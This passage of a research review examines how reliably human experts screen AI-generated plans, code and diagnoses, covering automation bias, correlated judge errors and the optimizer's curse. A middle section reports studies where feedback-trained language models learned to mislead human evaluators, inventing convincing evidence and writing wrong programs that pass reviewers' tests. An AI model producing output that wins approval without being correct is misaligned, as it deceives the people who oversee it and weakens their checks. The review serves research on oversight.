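| Poor candidates accepted | 50 | 95 | 9.5 |
| Poor share of accepted candidates | 10% | 68% | 19% |
| Share of good candidates rejected | 10% | 10% | 19% |

The second expert removes most of the poor candidates but nearly doubles the false rejections. If a list of 20 contains only one good plan, the two experts have a 19% chance of rejecting that plan.

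Experts are also more likely to accept at least one poor candidate when the list is long. If an expert rejects each poor candidate with probability r and the errors are independent, the chance of rejecting all n poor candidates is rⁿ, and the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − rⁿ. With r = 0.9, the chance of accepting at least one is 41% for five poor candidates and 88% for 20. To keep it below 10% for 20, the expert would have to reject 99.5% of poor candidates.

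### Do experts stay as accurate when poor candidates are rare?

These calculations treat r as fixed, but people often miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first showed this in visual search. As *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

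Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists with 5 to 30 years' experience. About 1% of cases in that work had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

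If AI-generated plans work the same way, an expert will catch a smaller share of the poor ones as the tool improves. Suppose a tool produces 5,000 poor plans in every 10,000, and the expert accepts 12% of them, or 600. A better tool produces only 100, but the expert accepts 30% of them, or 30. The better tool is still much safer, but accepted errors fall by a factor of 20 while poor plans fall by a factor of 50.

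*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies consistently trace the increase in misses when targets are rare to a shift in people's decision threshold. People can still tell targets from other things, but they demand more evidence before reporting one. Professionals show much the same pattern as novices. Attention may matter too, since *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) links the misses to lapses of concentration. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

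Feedback affects the direction of the shift. When people learn after each case whether they were right, they mostly hear that they were right to report nothing, and they become more reluctant to report a target. Without feedback, the shift is often weaker, and in some classification experiments it reversed, with people stretching a category to include more cases as real examples became rare. An expert who seldom learns how AI-generated plans turn out might therefore start rejecting acceptable plans instead of missing poor ones.

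Limited evidence from AI oversight suggests that people relax after good output. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. These numbers are small, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

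### When candidates or judges share an error

The 88% figure for 20 poor candidates applies when the expert's errors are independent. Suppose instead that all 20 contain the same flaw, and the expert either knows to look for it or doesn't. The chance that any of them passes is then only 10%, but if one passes, all 20 do. The expert accepts two poor candidates on average in both cases.

Errors that judges share do more damage than independent ones, because a second judge won't catch them. Suppose each expert accepts 10% of poor candidates, and half of those accepted have flaws that neither expert can see. If 5% of all candidates are good, 55% of the candidates that both experts accept will be poor, compared with 19% if their errors were independent.

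In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured this overlap among eight language models that judged answers to mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, compared with the roughly 15% expected if the judges had erred independently. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one increased the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges shared fewer errors, the same change cut that share by a quarter.

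A formula from survey research expresses the loss. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their combined opinion is about as informative as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent judges. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, cite a study of nine language-model judges with a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about two. However many judges there are, the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6 in this case. Nobody has established a general value of ρ for human experts judging AI output, but colleagues with the same training probably share some blind spots.

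### Generating until something passes

A common way to use an imperfect check is to keep generating candidates until one passes. Iyengar derives a formula for how often this gives a good result. In the notation above, let a = p × s be the chance that a candidate is good and accepted, and let b = a + (1 − p)(1 − r) be the chance that a candidate is accepted at all. If the user takes an accepted candidate at random from n, or nothing if none passes, then:

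chance of ending up with a good candidate = (a / b) × [1 − (1 − b)ⁿ]

When 5% of candidates are good and the expert judges with 90% accuracy, the chance of ending up with a good candidate is 4.5% with one candidate, 25% with 10 and 31% with 20. It never exceeds 32%, because only 32% of the candidates the expert accepts are good. Over the same range, the chance of ending up with a poor candidate rises from 9.5% to 53% to 65%. Generating more candidates makes the expert more likely to accept one, but doesn't make the accepted candidate more likely to be good.

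In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found such a ceiling in programming. They had language models generate programs until one passed a short set of tests, then used a much longer set to judge whether that program was correct. Some programs passed the short set but failed the long one, for example because they handled whole numbers correctly but not decimals. For many weaker models, programs that passed the short tests were still right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, and no number of attempts could close that gap.

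Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a value of 1 to each correct program and a penalty to each wrong program that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they highlight, even if generating programs was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

The formula above doesn't predict such a limit, because it assumes the same base rate for every task, while real tasks vary in difficulty. A model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so the tasks that need many attempts are mostly hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. By the same reasoning, an expert who has rejected three batches of plans should be more suspicious of a plausible plan in the fourth, because the tool may handle that request badly.

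Better models produce fewer wrong programs, but the wrong ones are harder to catch. On one set of programming tasks, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that programs that pass the tests are more likely to be wrong if they come from weaker models. For example, if a weak model gets 100 of 1,000 programs right and 1.5% of its 900 wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model gets 900 of 1,000 right and 31% of its 100 wrong programs pass, only about 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

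An expert may therefore reject a smaller share of errors from a tool's successor than from the tool itself. Raising the standard for acceptance might help. Iyengar compared how 19 automatic scoring models rated the answers of a larger and a smaller language model. With the same pass mark for both models, 16 of the 19 scorers passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. The larger model's answers scored higher whether they were right or wrong, and the difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the pass mark for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

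The right level of strictness also depends on the number of candidates. Iyengar examined an AI agent that fixed 32.5% of a set of software faults on its first attempt. Filtering that attempt with an automatic checker lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct fixes and there were no other attempts to replace them. A lenient filter helped when the agent had two attempts, and a stricter one helped when it had four or more. An expert can likewise tolerate more false rejections with many candidates than with one, provided several of the candidates are good.

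### Picking the best candidate

When the expert has to pick a winner, the relevant question is how good the top-rated candidate really is. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expert's judged value is true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, and its correlation with true quality is ρ. (This ρ measures the expert's accuracy, unlike the correlation between judges' errors above.)

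Because the error is independent of quality, ρ equals the standard deviation of true quality divided by that of judged value. If ρ is 0.5, judged values have a standard deviation of 1/0.5 = 2. Their variance is 4, with 1 from true quality and 3 from error. So on average, only a quarter of a candidate's judged advantage is real.

Let m(n) be the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. The top pick then has, on average:

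judged value = m(n) / ρ

true quality = ρ × m(n)

| Candidates | Judged value of top pick | True quality of top pick | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 0.58 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 2.31 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 0.93 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 3.76 |

The pick from 100 candidates is about half a standard deviation better here than the pick from 10, but the expert's expectations rise four times as much as the quality. Better judgement can help as much as a longer list. An expert whose judgements correlate with quality at 0.8 would get a pick with a quality of 1.23 from 10 candidates, almost what the weaker expert gets from 100.

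Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) named this systematic disappointment. It occurs even if the expert is not optimistic about any particular candidate, because overrated candidates are more likely to rank first. In the paper's simplest example, all the options are equally good and only the estimates differ. The top-ranked of three options then looks better than it is by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates, and the top-ranked of ten by 1.54.

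Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that doesn't require normal distributions. The option that looks best has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large. If the estimates are unbiased, the truly best option's overestimate is zero on average, so the average overestimate of the option that looks best cannot be negative.

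The curse weakens when the options clearly differ. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler consider three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of the estimates apart. The decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, more than twice the 0.22 they first published. When the spacing is two standard deviations, the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.21.

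The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't make the decision a bad one. In the example above, the top-rated candidate is still the best choice. The harm comes when people rely on the estimate, for example by promising a client the judged value or approving a project that only the inflated figure justifies.

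Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what the decision-maker expected beforehand. In the normal example, this means multiplying every judged value by ρ², or 0.25. The correction can change the ranking only if some judgements are more uncertain than others. Suppose an engineer rates a conventional design at 3, with an error variance of 1, and an unfamiliar one at 4, with an error variance of 3. The corrected values are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the conventional design is the better choice. Ben-Haim objects that people often don't know the probabilities this correction needs. An expert could estimate them only from a record of past judgements and results.

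The table also assumes that the candidates are independent. If all ten plans rely on the same forecast of demand, an error in that forecast raises or lowers all their judged values together. This shared error doesn't affect which plan is judged best, so it adds nothing to the average disappointment, but choosing among the plans can't remove it either.

Repetition also reduces the effective number of candidates. Bay and Yearick examined 256 answers from a small language model to each of 500 mathematics problems. On a typical problem, the answers were only about as varied as a set of 13 different answers, each equally common. If 100 plans were really 13 different plans with minor changes, the top pick's expected quality would be about 0.83 instead of 1.25.

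### When a larger pool makes the pick worse

A higher judged value no longer means a better candidate on average if some poor candidates are unusually convincing. If 2% of candidates are poor but highly persuasive, the chance that a pool of n contains at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10% for five candidates and 87% for 100.

The effect on the final choice depends on how bad these candidates are and how often they win. Suppose a persuasive candidate has a true quality of −2, and the expert always picks one when there is one. When there is none, the expert does as well as in the previous table.

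| Candidates | Chance of at least one persuasive poor candidate | Expected true quality of pick |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.26 |
| 20 | 33% | −0.04 |
| 100 | 87% | −1.57 |

Under these assumptions, the expert does best with five or six candidates. With 20, the expert does slightly worse than someone who picks an ordinary candidate at random. The assumptions are deliberately harsh, and an expert who saw through most of the persuasive candidates could benefit from a larger pool. But an expert with a good average record can still do worse with a larger pool, because the pick then depends almost entirely on the candidates the expert rates highest.

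In Iyengar's data, picking the highest-scoring answer worked better than picking at random on mathematics problems, but not on science questions. On the mathematics problems, the answer with the highest score from a combined set of automatic judges was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for a random pick among answers that a judge had accepted. On the science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for the random pick.

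A larger pool can also make agreement among the candidates more misleading. In Bay and Yearick's data, the most common of the 256 answers was right for only 45% of the problems, although at least one of the answers was right for 88%. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, generating more answers makes that wrong answer more likely to be the most common.

Training on human approval may be one reason that models produce poor but persuasive candidates. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared two small language models before and after this training. In one task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program written by a model, which they could run and test.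 The training barely improved correctness, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, and they also accepted more of the wrong output.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong output accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Predicted human judgements on similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
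| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the programming task, the simple tests stood in for human approval because students in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

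The people judging the trained models did not put in less effort. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from what the training rewarded rather than from further training itself.

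The trained model's wrong programs still had one apparent warning sign. They were more complex and had fewer helper functions, which made them harder to follow. Stroebl and colleagues similarly found that wrong programs that passed the basic tests broke rules on naming and commenting more often than correct ones. A reviewer who rejects code they can't follow might therefore catch some errors that simple tests miss, but also reject some correct programs.

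A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found a similar pattern in other kinds of text. After training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language it measured also became more common, including empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true statements that create a false impression. The study measured the language itself, so it does not show how many responses would have fooled an expert.

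Wen and colleagues' results are more direct, but their experiment used small models and strict time limits, and the evaluators were not senior specialists. Larger models may be more persuasive, but they are also right more often. Experts with more time might notice the invented evidence or write harder tests. The experiment did not compare evaluators with different levels of skill, so it does not show how much protection expertise gives.

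## How often do experts follow a machine's wrong recommendation?

Researchers in aviation and medicine have tested more directly how well expertise protects people from following wrong advice. In their experiments, a computer gives advice that is sometimes wrong, and the researchers score people's decisions against a reference standard. People followed roughly a quarter to four-fifths of the wrong recommendations, depending on the study.

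Some people would have made the same mistake without any advice, so a 50% rate of following wrong recommendations doesn't mean that the advice caused a mistake in half the cases. A low rate isn't always good, because an expert can achieve it by rejecting nearly everything, including correct advice.

### Airline pilots and a poor route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten had to sketch every route themselves, and a program calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Another ten could also have the program find the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the program also suggested a route automatically at the start of each case.

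In one of the four cases, the program suggested a risky route. Storms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio, and the route went east, through a gap between two severe thunderstorms. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, but summer storms in Texas are volatile, and the gap could have closed.

The eastern route was chosen by four of the ten pilots who received the suggestion automatically, three of the ten who could request a route, and one of the ten who could only sketch. With groups this small, the difference between four and one could easily be chance. There is clearer evidence that the program influenced the pilots in an easier case, where 18 of the 20 who could get a suggestion took the program's route past a storm, compared with two of the ten who sketched their own. Six of those ten stayed farther from the storm. Layton and colleagues considered both routes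 reasonable, so the influence did no harm in this case.

The pilots who chose the poor eastern route had not accepted it blindly. In the group with automatic suggestions, nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the ten who could only sketch. Several tried a western route but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence in its last third. They then took the eastern route by default and showed no sign of considering that the forecast might be wrong. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

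An expert could make the same mistake with a list of AI-generated plans. After finding a real fault in one plan, the expert may choose another without checking it as carefully.

Layton and colleagues think that sketching a route made pilots notice things they would have missed when reviewing one. To draw a route, a pilot had to choose each leg on a close-up map, which showed how near it came to the storm. Several then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved. Pilots who received a finished route mostly checked it on a national map and decided it looked fine. The researchers had made a similar mistake. They had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but didn't realise until they saw the results that this would affect the easier case.

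The program also prevented mistakes. In another case, four of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes themselves chose a southern route into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel than the northern route. Three of them had not looked at the wind map. Of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion from the program, 19 took the northern route.

### Automation bias

Psychologists studying cockpits in the 1990s used the term automation bias for the errors people make when they rely on a machine instead of checking for themselves. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They tested professional pilots in flight scenarios where two kinds of error were possible. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the machine without checking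 it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out.

Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that measured both in 80 students. The students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges were always accurate.

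The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The students estimated the aid's accuracy at about 82%, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain these errors. They had an accurate gauge in front of them, but they were busy with the target and often didn't check it.

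Even so, students with the aid handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 without it. A manager who looked only at that total might not notice that the aid had caused new errors. Omission errors could also occur when an AI tool reviews its own plans, because an expert who sees no warning may assume that someone has checked.

### Radiologists and mammograms

Students in a simulator have no professional skill to protect them from a machine's wrong recommendations. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the suggestions were simulated. The first ten were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation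 or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists | Advice right | Advice wrong | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the right rating, but they still gave a wrong one more than half the time. When the advice was right, all three experience groups did almost equally well, so a hospital could not tell from those cases which of its radiologists would reject wrong advice.

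These figures compare cases with right and wrong advice, but they do not show how the same radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a larger study that includes that comparison. In a simulated diagnostic task, wrong AI advice reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals to significantly below their unaided level. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this figure probably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

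### Planted errors in a language model's advice

A language model can give a doctor a full argument for its diagnosis, including reasons to doubt the alternatives. Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors respond when that argument is wrong, in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

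The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included practice in evaluating their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Three reviewers, who did not know which group each physician was in, scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

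Physicians whose advice contained the planted errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. They also named the right diagnosis as their first choice less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the altered group was sound. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the adjusted drop in correct first choices on those cases was about 37 points, close to the drop among Dratsch's very experienced radiologists. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

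Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The trial couldn't test whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 physicians, in which those who saw accuracy ratings alongside ChatGPT-5.1's advice scored significantly higher. Some of the harm therefore seems avoidable.

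### Are planted errors a fair test?

Researchers who alter a model's advice choose what kind of mistake it contains, and that mistake may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own. Planted errors are also unusually frequent. Dratsch's simulated system was wrong in 30% of the later cases, and the altered advice in Pakistan was wrong in half.

High error rates could distort the results. A doctor who sees several bad recommendations in an hour may become suspicious and check the rest. People also often miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so doctors might catch a smaller share of a system's errors when it makes few of them.

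Models tend to make mistakes on hard cases, where doctors also make mistakes, so a doctor who agrees with a model's wrong diagnosis may have reached it independently. Researchers can be more confident that the advice caused the mistake if they plant an error in a case that doctors usually get right.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied a model's own errors in a way that could distinguish doctors following those errors from doctors making the same ones by coincidence. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The cases were deliberately difficult. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation and produced a changing list of possible diagnoses with brief reasons. The doctors could see the list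 in 140 randomly chosen consultations. In the other 120, the assistant still ran, but the list was hidden.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see the suggestion and 19 of 47 (40%) if it was hidden. Most of the agreement would therefore probably have occurred without the advice, but without the hidden condition, researchers could have attributed all of it to automation bias. The difference of about 17 points was not statistically significant.

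When the assistant's diagnosis was correct, doctors ranked it first in 82% of consultations where they could see it (73 of 89) and 64% where they couldn't (47 of 73). Seeing the suggestion raised agreement by about the same amount when it was wrong. If the doctors had been good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, the increase should have been much larger for the right ones. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant visible and 65% without it, because the assistant was right more often than wrong.

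Thirteen doctors are too few to settle the matter, and one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Still, the result suggests that raw agreement with a model's own mistakes exaggerates the model's influence, which supports part of the objection to planted errors. It gives no reason to think that doctors are good at spotting those mistakes.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some evidence from real clinics. It describes a trial of PreA, a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers tried to distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used PreA from those of other doctors, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

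This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's output wholesale, but weaker evidence that they rejected its errors. A doctor who followed one wrong suggestion in every hundred consultations would hardly change the overall pattern of notes, and doctors who ignored the chatbot completely would produce the same result.

### When the advice is a list

Like the assistant in Madrid, one version of the advice that Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists listed several diagnoses. GPT-4 itself made all the errors in the advice. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis much more often when it came first in a list of five than when it appeared alone.

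The correct diagnosis was at the top of the AI's list in 13 of the 20 cases and lower on the list in three others. In those three cases, a radiologist could have rejected the top diagnosis and found the right one further down. Radiologists with the list were only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Radiologists who received one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the unaided group.

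Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named possibilities can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others. They cite research on fault trees, diagrams that show the possible causes of a failure. People shown such a diagram tend not to notice when important causes are missing. A radiologist given five plausible diagnoses may likewise choose one of them even though none fits the images well.

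The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the list also gave a short justification for each diagnosis, while the step-by-step version developed one argument at length. GPT-4's answers also varied with the format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists who saw the list were right 96% of the time, about the same as with step-by-step reasoning (94%) and better than with a single diagnosis and little or no explanation (90%). Much of the list's disadvantage therefore came from cases where GPT-4 did better in another format.

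The radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis somewhat more often when its explanation was also wrong than when the explanation was correct, both with the list and with a single diagnosis. These comparisons included few cases, so the differences may not be reliable. But a correct explanation might reveal that a wrong diagnosis doesn't fit, so a wrong explanation may support it better.

### How much does experience protect people?

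Dratsch's mammogram study is the best evidence that experience helps people resist wrong AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites research in which junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with such advice more often than their more expert colleagues did.

Other studies found that experience gave little or no protection. Among Layton's pilots, neither the amount nor the type of flying experience was apparently related to performance. All of them were professionals, though, so the study could not compare experts with beginners. Mosier's group found in one study that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, perhaps because years of flying with reliable equipment had given them less reason to check it.

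The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Accuracy varied with the kind of advice in broadly the same way for those with more than 12 years in radiology and those with less. Even on cases in their own field, specialists did not clearly benefit from the list, which raised their accuracy by less than four points, compared with 13 for step-by-step reasoning. These comparisons concern overall accuracy, so they don't directly show whether senior radiologists followed fewer wrong diagnoses.

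In Madrid, the quarter of doctors with the lowest unaided accuracy improved by about 35 percentage points with the assistant, while the quarter with the highest showed no clear change. The assistant also seemed to help most on the hardest cases and to reduce accuracy by about eight points on the easiest. Cusacovich and colleagues rightly treat these results as exploratory, because they used the same unaided consultations to rank the doctors and to measure the improvement. Some doctors probably ranked low because of bad luck in those consultations and would seem to improve even with a useless assistant.

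The findings may be mixed because experience helps when experts can check the advice against evidence they know how to read. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition suggest the same thing. A very experienced radiologist can see from a mammogram that the suggested rating doesn't fit. Layton's pilots also had the knowledge they needed, but a finished route on a national map gave them little reason to use it. Research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* partly supports this explanation, since people deferred to AI more when its output was harder to verify.

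Even in the mammogram study, the very experienced radiologists were wrong on most of the cases where the advice was wrong. A hospital that relied on a senior doctor to catch such errors would miss fewer of them, but still many.

### Rejecting good advice

Doctors also reject correct advice. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists gave a different answer in 10% to 19% of cases where GPT-4's single diagnosis was correct. When GPT-4 gave a list of diagnoses, they disagreed with a correct top diagnosis in 12% to 25% of cases. When it gave step-by-step reasoning, the rate fell to between 6% and 9%. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who had its advice.

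Earlier trials found a similar gap. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine did not reason significantly better with GPT-4 than with their usual resources, and GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians who used it. One proposed explanation is that the physicians lacked skill in prompting the model, so they may never have seen some of the good advice it could have given.

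Whether an expert improves on a machine depends on how the two kinds of error balance. Suppose each case has one right answer. Let m be the share of cases in which the machine is right, e the share of its right recommendations that the expert rejects, and c the share of its wrong recommendations that the expert corrects. To correct one, the expert has to reject it and also find the right answer. Then:

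accuracy of the expert with the machine = m × (1 − e) + (1 − m) × c

The expert does better than the machine alone only if c is greater than m × e / (1 − m). The table gives this threshold for three machines.

| Machine's accuracy | Expert rejects 5% of right advice | Expert rejects 10% | Expert rejects 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Must correct 7.5% of errors | 15% | 30% |
| 83% | 24% | 49% | 98% |
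| 95% | 95% | Impossible | Impossible |

As the machine improves, the expert has fewer errors to correct and more chances to reject a correct recommendation by mistake. Habitual scepticism that helps with a mediocre tool can therefore do harm with a good one.

In the Madrid consultations, the visible assistant was right in 89 of 140 cases. Doctors put a different diagnosis first in 16 of those 89. The study's totals imply that they put the right diagnosis first in only 6 of the 51 cases where the assistant was wrong. Their first diagnosis was therefore right in 79 cases, 10 fewer than the assistant's total. This comparison may favour the assistant because it could apparently mark more than one diagnosis as highly likely. When Cusacovich and colleagues compared whole lists of up to three diagnoses, they found no significant difference between the doctors and the assistant alone.

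When a machine is much more accurate than an expert, the expert can reject few of its right answers without lowering accuracy. For example, a diagnostic system might be right on 83% of a set of very hard cases, while physicians working without it are right on 36%. These figures wouldn't show how often physicians would reject the system's advice.

A physician who recognised every wrong answer the system gave on the hard cases, and then found the right one 36% of the time, would raise accuracy by about 6 percentage points (0.17 × 0.36). If the same physician also rejected more than about 7% of the system's right answers, the losses would exceed the gains. If the system were right on 80% of cases and physicians on 47%, that limit would be about 12%.

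Real physicians would probably need to be even more careful, because they don't recognise every error and the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for them too. Radiologists in Spitzer's experiment usually exceeded the 7% limit, although they were judging a weaker system and had reason to be more sceptical of it.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists other tasks on which language models reportedly outperform physicians, including choosing tests with cost in mind and managing diabetes. Many of the comparisons use simulated patients, which limits what they show about ordinary care. A doctor in a clinic may notice that a patient is frightened, confused or much sicker than the written record suggests, and has good reason to override a system that lacks this information.

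Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Rejecting some good advice can make sense if it prevents a few very harmful mistakes, such as falsely reassuring a patient who has cancer, or if the doctor responds to doubt by ordering a test that will settle the question.

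## How well do experts judge AI-generated ideas, research, code and text?

Most of the doctors in those studies judged cases with a known diagnosis. Much skilled work has no known right answer when an expert has to accept or reject it. A research idea may take months to test, a program may cause trouble only when someone tries to change it, and reviewers may never agree about a finished paper. Researchers studying these judgments can wait for the result or measure how far experts agree.

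### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford began by testing ideas on paper, in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, each proposed a new way of prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 rough ideas on each of the same seven topics, though only about 200 per topic were distinct. It then developed these into proposals and ranked them. Seventy-nine specialists scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who or what had written them, spending about half an hour on each.

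The specialists rated the AI proposals more novel than the human ones (5.64 against 4.84) and about as good overall (4.85 against 4.68). The comparison may make the AI system look better than it is, because most of the researchers thought of their ideas on the spot and considered them about average for their own work.

One of the study's authors also picked 49 of the AI proposals by hand. Only 17 of them were among the system's top 49, and reviewers gave the hand-picked set a better overall score, 5.34 on average. This is a rare direct test of an expert picking from AI-generated options, and the expert seems to have picked better than the model did. But the picks were judged by other experts' opinions of the proposals, which turned out to be a poor guide to results.

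In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea from the first study. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI system, and the researchers were not told which kind they had. Each spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Then 58 specialists reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

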